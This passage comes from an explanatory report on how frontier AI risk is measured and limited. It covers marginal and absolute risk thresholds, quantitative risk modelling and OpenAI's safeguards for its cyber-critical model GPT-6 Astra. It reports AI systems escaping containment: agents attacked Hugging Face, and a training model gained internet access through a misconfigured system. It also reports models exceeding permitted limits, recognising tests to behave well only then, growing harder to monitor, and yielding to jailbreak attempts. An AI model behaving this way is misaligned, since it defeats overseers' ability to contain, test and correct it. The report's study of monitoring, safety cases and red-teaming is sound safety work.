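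The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model gives harmful health advice, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, and a competitor's bad advice to other people doesn't reduce that damage. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second model with the same chance can roughly double the total risk.

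*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two developers, it is 96%, so the third adds just 3.2 percentage points. If each had a 1% chance instead, the third would add 0.98 points, which is nearly all of its own risk. So when the risks are independent, a developer can claim to add much less than its own risk only if the others already make a catastrophe very likely.

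Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They contrast competitor clauses, which let the least careful developer set the standard, with GAMAB, a European transport rule that uses the existing state of the art as its baseline.

### Ten small steps

Total risk can also grow without anybody lowering a safeguard. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two baselines for measuring a new model's added risk. One excludes modern AI, such as a baseline of 2023 technology, and the other includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent about specifying which they use. They warn that under the second baseline, each model may look safe compared with existing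 ones while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose each release carries 10% more risk than the one before. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.1 to the power of *n* times the original:

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Risk as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 1.10 |
| 5th | 10% | 1.61 |
| 10th | 10% | 2.59 |
| 20th | 10% | 6.73 |

A company that limited risk to 50% above the original level would stop at the fifth release, but it would never stop if it applied that limit to the increase over the latest model.

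Small increases in risk from one model to the next are also hard to detect. Imagine a trial in which 10% of volunteers complete a difficult laboratory task with the old model's help and 11% with the new one's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, researchers would need about 11,600 people in each group. A company is unlikely to run a trial that big for every release, so it could honestly report each time that it had found no significant increase. The growth is easier to measure against a fixed baseline. If the success rate has reached 26% by the tenth release, comparing that release with the original would take only about 70 people in each group.

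Real risk won't necessarily rise this steadily, and it can fall if safeguards or society's defences improve. But developers take the problem seriously. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "risk creep" and describes the choice of baseline as an open question.

### The case for comparing anyway

The Forum also gives two arguments against a fixed baseline. The world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a standard from 2023 goes out of date. And a developer that keeps to it while others don't may fall behind without making anyone safer. Anthropic expands on the second argument, saying that if careful developers pause and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has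 not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

That could be a good reason for a careful company to keep competing, but it doesn't make the company's model any safer. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge absolute risk matters because a government deciding whether to restrict the whole industry needs to know the total risk.

A more basic defence is that absolute risk is often impossible to measure. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework from Australia's national science agency, argue that absolute thresholds "are rarely workable in practice" when nobody knows the correct answers. They give four reasons why the answers may be missing:

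- Nobody can know them. A court can't find out what a detained suspect would have done on bail.
- They arrive late. A supplier's fraud may surface years after an organisation approved it.
- They cost too much. Three experts could each spend five hours on a research paper, but not on every paper submitted.
- Organisations choose not to collect them, for example because staff resist having their accuracy tracked.

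MARIA instead measures the difference between the old process and the new one in up to three ways. It checks whether each gives stable answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. It compares them on benchmarks and on practical measures such as speed. It can also have them compete in games, for instance to persuade each other. One beats the other only if it is no worse on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, evaluators must call the two incomparable and say what further tests could settle the matter.

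In the framework's example, two people at an organisation score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If their overall scores differ by more than a set amount, say one point, a third person reviews the application. The organisation wants to replace one reviewer with a language model. It has no record of which past scores were right, but it can measure how the new pair's scores differ from the old pair's.

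Such differences can be misleading. A program that gave every application a 3 might look better than a person on both measures, because it would be perfectly consistent and would call in the third reviewer only when the human's score was below 2 or above 4. Comparing the spread of scores, as MARIA also recommends, would reveal this problem. It might not reveal that a program with a normal range of scores was rewarding polished writing over good proposals.

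In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning in a template for safety cases, which they apply to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. They accept that arguing a system is "no worse than baseline" gives a safety case a weaker foundation than classical engineering does, partly because many existing processes were never formally certified. They also warn that the system's owner may have no control over an outside supplier's updates to the underlying model. A comparison made before an update may no longer apply afterwards.

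### Where a relative test works

The tender system is a good candidate for a relative test because it replaces an existing process that stays the same during the comparison. The organisation has also used that process for years. MARIA explicitly assumes that the process's risk is tolerable, though Chen and colleagues admit that people often accept a process only because it has caused no major failure or because nothing better exists. If the old reviewers were biased, an equally biased AI would pass the test.

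Waymo's comparison on city streets meets these conditions fairly well. A robotaxi trip often replaces a human-driven one, the human crash rate changes slowly, and society has long tolerated that rate. A new general-purpose model usually meets none of them. It adds to the models already in use, the baseline changes with each release, and no public body has agreed that the previous model's risk was acceptable.

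Relative measurements of risk can still be useful if they are checked against a fixed limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing models with "appropriate base cases" to decide whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial. It also recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. A company could follow this advice by measuring every model against the same 2023 baseline and limiting the total increase in risk. It could then use comparisons with competitors only to decide which safeguards are worth adding within that limit.

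Loss of control is different because the risk was practically zero before modern AI. Subtracting that baseline leaves the model's entire risk, and somebody has to decide how much of it is acceptable. Using the company's previous model as the baseline avoids that decision only by assuming that the previous model's risk was tolerable. By that standard, a new OpenAI model could pass if it broke into other companies' systems no more often than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

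## Numerical limits on the risk from frontier AI

One way to decide how much risk is acceptable is to write down a number. An absolute risk target is a fixed limit on the probability of a given harm, set without reference to how people or other AI models perform. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose such limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In its simplest form, the limit is

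probability of harm of severity *S* or worse in a year ≤ *p*

Under US aviation guidance, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A numerical limit on risk remains meaningful when a system is better than every human. A model could make fewer mistakes than any expert and still have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster this year.

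The same *p* can be strict or lax depending on what it covers. US rocket launches used to have three limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. Limits for AI also need to account for the total risk across models. If 20 models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, each meets a limit of 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18%. To keep the total at 1%, a government would have to limit each model to about 0.05%.

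A limit on expected loss, which is probability multiplied by severity, treats losing ten lives every year the same as a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000. But a country can recover more easily from losing ten people a year than from losing 10,000 at once. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill different numbers of people.

### From a limit to safeguards

No test gives a model's yearly probability of catastrophe. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns the limit, which it calls a risk tolerance, into two things a developer can measure. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. For a given tolerance, each level of danger requires a minimum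 level of protection.

Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of a particular kind of attack, and that blocking a share of the requests for help reduces the risk by the same share. With invented risks, the requirement looks like this:

| Model's hacking ability | Yearly risk without safeguards | Requests the safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 50% |
| Medium | 10% | 90% |
| High | 50% | 98% |

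A developer that can block only 95% of requests has to hold back the most capable model.

As an example of a risk tolerance, Campos and colleagues use a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that rate, the chance of at least one such attack within a decade is about 65%, which shows why people should see the number.

The difficulty is in the table's middle column. Somebody has to work out how much risk a given level of ability creates.

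### Estimating the risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to do this, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, as do most of the people behind the tolerance framework. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. In cybersecurity, combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities, so the researchers keep a few that are plausible and representative.
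2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. For an attack, these are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate every part as it would be without AI, using past rates and incident reports where they exist.
4. Choose indicators of what AI adds. These are mostly benchmarks whose tasks resemble the steps of the attack.
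5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and works out the harm each time, which gives a range of possible totals.

Here is a simple version with invented numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 40 |
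| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $48 million |

The expected damage rises almost fivefold, even though no factor more than doubles. A test of how much the model improves an attacker's chance of success would measure only the increase from 5% to 8%.

For the fifth step, the researchers arrange a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts a question such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if that task were the hardest its model could reliably solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then answer again. Each gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. When a new model comes out, its benchmark score shows which answers apply.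 This method stops working once models solve nearly every task, so researchers need to replace the benchmarks regularly.

A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field. To save time, Murray and colleagues also used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. The model's estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. This is mildly encouraging, but the simulated experts may all share the model's mistakes, which would be another case of common-cause failure.

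The method also has several omissions that make the risk look smaller. The experts' ranges describe the average attack, so they understate the total when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage. The chosen scenarios favour attacks that have happened before. The calculation also ignores the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose a new model is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, 100 groups make one attempt each, with a 1% chance of success. If it helps a lot, 300 groups make one attempt each, with a 3% chance. The expected number of successes is five, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average chance gives only four.

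Murray and colleagues had hoped to estimate total risk, but each scenario needed so much detail that they could cover only part of the range of scenarios. So even accurate estimates could show that an AI model exceeds a limit on total risk, if the risk from the covered scenarios alone is above it, but couldn't show that the model stays within the limit.

### A test with false estimates

To check their review process, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The probabilities described a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, in which criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand payment. The researchers warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values.

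| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gain administrator control | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collect the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

He objected to all three and leaned towards the original each time. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

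That is a generous reading of a test on one person who knew to look for false numbers, since real errors come without a warning. For two of the three altered estimates, he said only that the number was a little high. The published log covers only the altered steps, so it doesn't show whether he also objected to genuine estimates. Spotting a changed number also doesn't show that the original was right, and the researchers marked the evidence for all three originals as weak.

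The errors also partly cancel. Multiplying the original estimates gives a 32% chance of getting through these three steps, and multiplying the false estimates gives 19%. Someone who saw only the final result might never suspect that one input had fallen from 90% to 25%, which is a good reason to publish every step of an estimate.

### What a clean record can prove

A developer might prefer to skip the experts and point to a record without accidents. For rare harms, such a record proves very little.

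Suppose an event has a probability *r* in each trial. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*rn*)

If *r* is the rate of an event per trial, the chance of seeing no event in *n* independent trials falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* trials with no event, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

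| Limit to demonstrate | Record needed, with no events at all |
|---|---|
| One bypassed safeguard per 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
| One death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| One failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for one plane |
| One catastrophe per 10,000 years | 30,000 years |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall short of the requirement in the second row even with no deaths. One death would raise that requirement to about 474 million miles.

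A developer can run 300 attempts to get past its safeguards, as in the first row, but the result applies only to similar attempts, just as KataGo's record applied only to ordinary opponents.

A clean record is even weaker evidence about the future than the table suggests. A billion conversations without a catastrophe are consistent with a rate of three per billion. At that rate, the next billion conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one. To show that the chance over the coming year is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 years of equally heavy use without a catastrophe. If use is about to grow tenfold, it would need about 3,000 years at the current level. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a new model may not fail at the same rate as the old one.

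When a harm must not happen even once, the developer has to make the safety case before there is any useful track record. Aircraft makers face the same problem. As Campos and colleagues describe, aviation and nuclear engineers map the sequences of failures that could lead to disaster and estimate the probability of each step. Suppose a crash requires three independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. The combined rate is one in a billion per hour. About 3,000 hours of testing without a failure can support the figure for each system, so the manufacturer doesn't have to fly three billion hours before selling the plane.

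This shortcut works only if the systems fail independently. If a shared defect disables all three once in a million hours, the true rate is about a thousand times the limit, and 3,000 hours of testing would almost certainly miss the defect. Developers also often protect AI with several layers of safeguards. If two of those layers are copies of one model, or were trained on the same examples, multiplying their failure rates gives far too low an estimate of how often both fail together.

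### What companies have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for numerical limits on risk in the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. It found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, or documented a process for choosing one.

Some companies give a value for the harm *S* but none for its probability *p*. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and the company sets no tolerance for loss of control. No company could honestly promise a *p* of zero, but a policy that allows any *p* rules nothing out. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and says its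 levels for misaligned models are too exploratory to have acceptance criteria.

Stelling and colleagues also scored each policy on 65 criteria. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on risk tolerances and thresholds, the lowest of the four parts.

The authors work at SaferAI and score companies against its framework, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI. The finding about tolerances depends much less on judgment, because anyone can check whether a policy states a probability. A company might have internal limits that it doesn't publish, but outsiders can't hold it to those.

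The assessment used Anthropic's policy from May 2025. The 2026 rewrite moved further from a numerical limit by dropping the company's unconditional promise to keep absolute risk acceptable.

Companies have a legal reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. A company that wrote "at most 1% a year" would give the state a specific limit to test, while a broken promise to avoid "severe" risk is hard to prove. Governments that want numerical limits will probably have to require them.

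### Who should choose the number?

In other dangerous industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies then have to show that they meet it. Behrens and Özcan found this in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. US nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million.

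Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that limits for AI should also be chosen through democratic deliberation. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. This division of labour is sensible because an engineer may know better than anyone how likely an accident is, but has no special authority to decide how many deaths a benefit is worth. A company has even less claim to decide, because it earns the profits while other people bear much of the risk.

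Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, also reject average human performance as the limit. They argue that AI failures differ distinctly and unpredictably from human ones, so regulators should treat AI like other safety-critical technology even when it does a person's job.

Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits, and they describe three ways to choose a level: look at the risks people already accept in daily life, copy another industry, or weigh the costs against the benefits. The first allows some comparison with humans. A regulator could start from the danger people accept from human drivers and write it down as a fixed number, which wouldn't rise if human driving got worse.

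The most common way to set a numerical risk limit is to copy one from another industry, but this could go badly wrong for AI. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. For 5,000 people living near a factory, that allows one expected death every 200 years. For a technology that affects all eight billion people on Earth, the same limit allows 8,000 expected deaths a year. There is also no standard limit to copy for large accidents. The permitted probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

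Weighing costs and benefits avoids this problem but is harder to do. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and used company revenue to estimate the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit because it could leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery and include spending that customers had only moved from one company to another.

Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that people want automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers and do not accept them just for being as safe. Nees found in 2019 that most people think they drive better than average. A car that beats the average driver therefore doesn't sound like an improvement to them. In 2021 Shariff and colleagues attributed the demand for greater safety partly to people's greater moral outrage when a machine causes harm. Rafe and Das (2026) review these studies in *Community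 Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*.

Rafe and Das also analysed a national US survey. If people compared machines with the drivers around them, those more worried about dangerous local driving should have had a clearly higher opinion of AI drivers. The overall effect of this worry was close to zero. Worry about local drivers was associated with a slightly better opinion of AI driving but also less enthusiasm for AI in general, and the two roughly cancelled out.

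A regulator shouldn't simply turn these preferences into a limit. If people demand a car five times as safe as a human driver, and the best one available is only three times as safe, banning it will cause more deaths than allowing it. The preferences also don't transfer easily to frontier AI, because "five times safer than a human" has no obvious meaning for a disaster that no single person could cause. It would be more useful to show the public the estimated risks, benefits and uncertainty, and ask them about the actual choice. Regulators have some experience with this, since the US nuclear regulator consulted the public when it set its safety goals.

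### Are the numbers made up?

One objection to a limit such as 1 in 10,000 is that the estimate a company compares with it may be little more than opinion, even though the limit sounds scientific. Koessler and colleagues take this objection seriously because there is little data from past incidents and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. They warn that a company that wants to release a model could choose convenient assumptions and get the result it needs "with an added veneer of plausibility". Ziosi and colleagues likewise find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI.

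Even the method of averaging experts' estimates can decide whether a model is allowed. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for probabilities this far apart, is 1 in 1,000. With a limit of 1%, the model would fail if regulators used the ordinary average but pass if they used the geometric one.

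Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are worse than numbers because nobody can prove them wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays flat, the modelers have to find the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove. Numbers also reveal disagreements, since two experts who both call a disaster "unlikely" may mean 20% and 0.1%.

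This reply is convincing for common crimes such as ransomware, but much less so for catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe are almost as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 per year as if it is 1 in 10,000, so researchers can't learn from events which estimate was right until it is too late. They can still test some of the steps used to produce an estimate. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with a cyber task. If those predictions are badly wrong, there is reason to distrust the larger estimate, which relies on the same methods.

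A company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster, even if it never states a number. An estimate of that probability is falsely precise when it leaves out the uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 1%, the best guess is 0.1%, and the plausible range runs from 0.001% to 10%. The best guess is below the limit, but the top of the range is ten times the limit. A rule that used the top of the range would give developers a reason to reduce the uncertainty before release, but it would also delay some models that are safe. The public should therefore decide whether the limit applies to the best guess or to the top of the range.

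Koessler and colleagues suggest several ways to make the estimates harder to manipulate. Regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. They could also ask different people to estimate different steps, so that nobody can easily steer the total. Even so, Koessler and colleagues don't think current estimates are reliable enough to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. For now, they would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. An estimate above the limit could also oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to let outsiders run further tests. If estimates become more reliable, the limits could inform release decisions more directly.

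## GPT-6 Astra: safeguards that rise with capability

Even without a reliable estimate of risk, a company can decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards such a model must have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the highest level in any of these areas.

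### What "High" and "Critical" mean

The framework has two levels. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts it, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. For cyberattacks, the levels work like this:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (either is enough) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
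| When safeguards must be ready | Before release, and before large-scale use inside OpenAI | During development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |
| If they aren't ready | OpenAI doesn't release the model | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough |

Neither definition depends on how well people can hack, so both still apply to a model that hacks better than any human. The thresholds for AI research refer to people. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". As with Anthropic's weapons threshold, matching or beating people is a reason for stronger safeguards.

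### How Astra reached the top level

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any Astra work that didn't meet tighter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training.

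OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), about seven months after the first High model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two undisclosed flaws.

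Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI said it had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions by itself. It trained the model to refuse more requests, added software that looks for misuse, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its actions. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

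That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the other safeguards may catch the attacker first, which is why the company doesn't rely on refusals alone.

At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Other customers got a more restricted version, whose monitors can interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but that tasks run through the API stop.

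The rule for Critical models is more flexible than it sounds. OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are good enough to end a halt, and in August it stopped some of the work on Astra while continuing the rest under stricter controls. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, but two weeks later it classified Astra using the old thresholds.

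*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The Astra announcement has the same problem. It gives the 91.5% refusal rate but no minimum acceptable rate.

Still, the threshold led OpenAI to tighten security while it was unsure whether Astra was Critical, and to delay parts of the model's development and release.

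### Why requirements should rise after parity

An employer watches a trainee closely and an experienced worker less closely. Under the parity view, employers should treat AI the same way, because once a system does a job as well as people do, checking everything it does takes a lot of work and catches few mistakes.

The argument for strengthening safeguards as models become more capable is that weak models are safe because of what they can't do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had given it confidence in releasing them, because even without safeguards they weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like hacking. Once a model can break into a bank, its limitations no longer protect the bank, so its developer needs evidence that the model won't do it or that something will stop it.

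The harm a model can be expected to do in a year is roughly

tasks × chance of a dangerous action × chance that checks miss it × damage if they do

A better model may be less likely to do something dangerous, but the other three terms can all grow. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Chance of a dangerous action per task | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
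| Chance that checks miss it | 20% | 40% |
| Damage if they do | $1 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage a year | $2 million | $20 million |

The newer model is ten times less likely to do something dangerous on a given task, but each dangerous action does ten times as much damage, so expected damage per task is $2 for both models. If people doing the same work also caused $2 of damage per task, both models would meet the human-parity criterion. To bring the yearly total back to $2 million, the newer model's chance of a dangerous action would have to fall to 1 in 10 million.

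Each of these increases is plausible. Customers give a better model more work, and a model that can break into well-defended systems can do more damage. The checks may also get worse. OpenAI has found that its models became harder to monitor as they became more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The chance of a dangerous action is also the number developers know least about. They estimate it from tests and from experience with earlier models, and both become less reliable as models improve. A capable model may recognise a test and behave well only during it. And good behaviour by an earlier model that couldn't have done much damage is weak evidence of how a more capable model will behave.

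The parity view is right that skilled people need less of the supervision trainees get. That supervision mostly prevents clumsy mistakes, which become rarer with skill. But employers keep other checks in place for skilled people. A bank still audits a trader who is good at her job, and it usually adds controls as she handles more money. A company that uses Astra could likewise spend less time checking the code Astra writes for slips, while watching more closely which systems it connects to.

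### Safety cases before training

Most of the framework's rules for High models apply when OpenAI wants to release a model or use it widely. But the July attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and the next incident happened during training, on 20 September, when a research model exploited a badly configured part of the internet's address system and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

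OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests this model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within such limits. So a developer can't assume that good behaviour will carry over, even to a new version of the same model.

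On 28 September OpenAI called for structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) may continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, but OpenAI wants them while the model is still learning.

Its guidelines cover how to train a model to behave, how to contain it and how to monitor it. For example, developers should:

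- have their own models attack the training environment to find ways out
- keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter
- measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training can't continue
- hide the model's reasoning from the software that scores its work, so that training doesn't teach it to conceal its intentions.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's training guidelines don't cover deployment. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody responded to a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. On 27 June, staff saw an alert but let the test continue. The automatic pause would help with failures like that only if the people responding were also readier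 to stop a run.

The company admits in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of ability adds complexity that is hard to predict. An aircraft maker can calculate a design's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, but there is no similar way to calculate how a half-trained model will behave when it gets stuck on an impossible task.

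By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier models should train without live internet access, and describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out. These precautions are much stronger than those OpenAI took in July. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees some decisions, but the people reviewing the evidence still work for a company that earns more if the model goes ahead.

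### Measuring ability beyond the human range

Safeguards can rise with capability only if somebody can measure capability. METR, the organisation where two of the July investigators work, expresses it in hours of skilled human work. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

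This worked well when models failed at many tasks people could finish in an afternoon. But few of METR's tasks take a person more than 16 hours, and METR considers estimates above that length unreliable. If a model solves most of the tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and its estimated position depends on how one extends the curve past them.

Suppose a model solves 18 of 20 one-hour tasks. The table shows the time horizon implied by different results on another 20 tasks that each take a person eight hours:

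| Eight-hour tasks solved | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 64 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 280 hours |
| 17 of 20 | about 19,500 hours |

Increasing the number of successes from 16 to 17 changes the estimate from seven weeks of full-time work to almost ten years. METR uses more tasks and better statistics than this example, but it still has to extend the curve beyond its data. In June 2026 it got three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not treat them as robust.

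METR could add longer tasks, but it would need to time several people on each one, and a 280-hour task takes one person seven weeks. METR also can't time people on tasks nobody can do. Time horizons are therefore least informative about the models for which companies most need to choose safeguards.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking avoids some of this difficulty because it describes something the model can do, and experts can check that an attack works by running it. Checking is much harder for AI research, because showing that an agent is better than human research scientists would require judging the quality of research that human scientists might struggle to follow.

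On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits, set out in *People must remain in control of the future* by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. This approach would use the comparison with people to set a maximum for capability, whereas the human-parity criterion uses it to set a minimum for safety.

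To decide when a model has reached a limit, they suggest using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each of the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Companies can calculate perplexity without timing people or having to keep writing harder tasks. The idea builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

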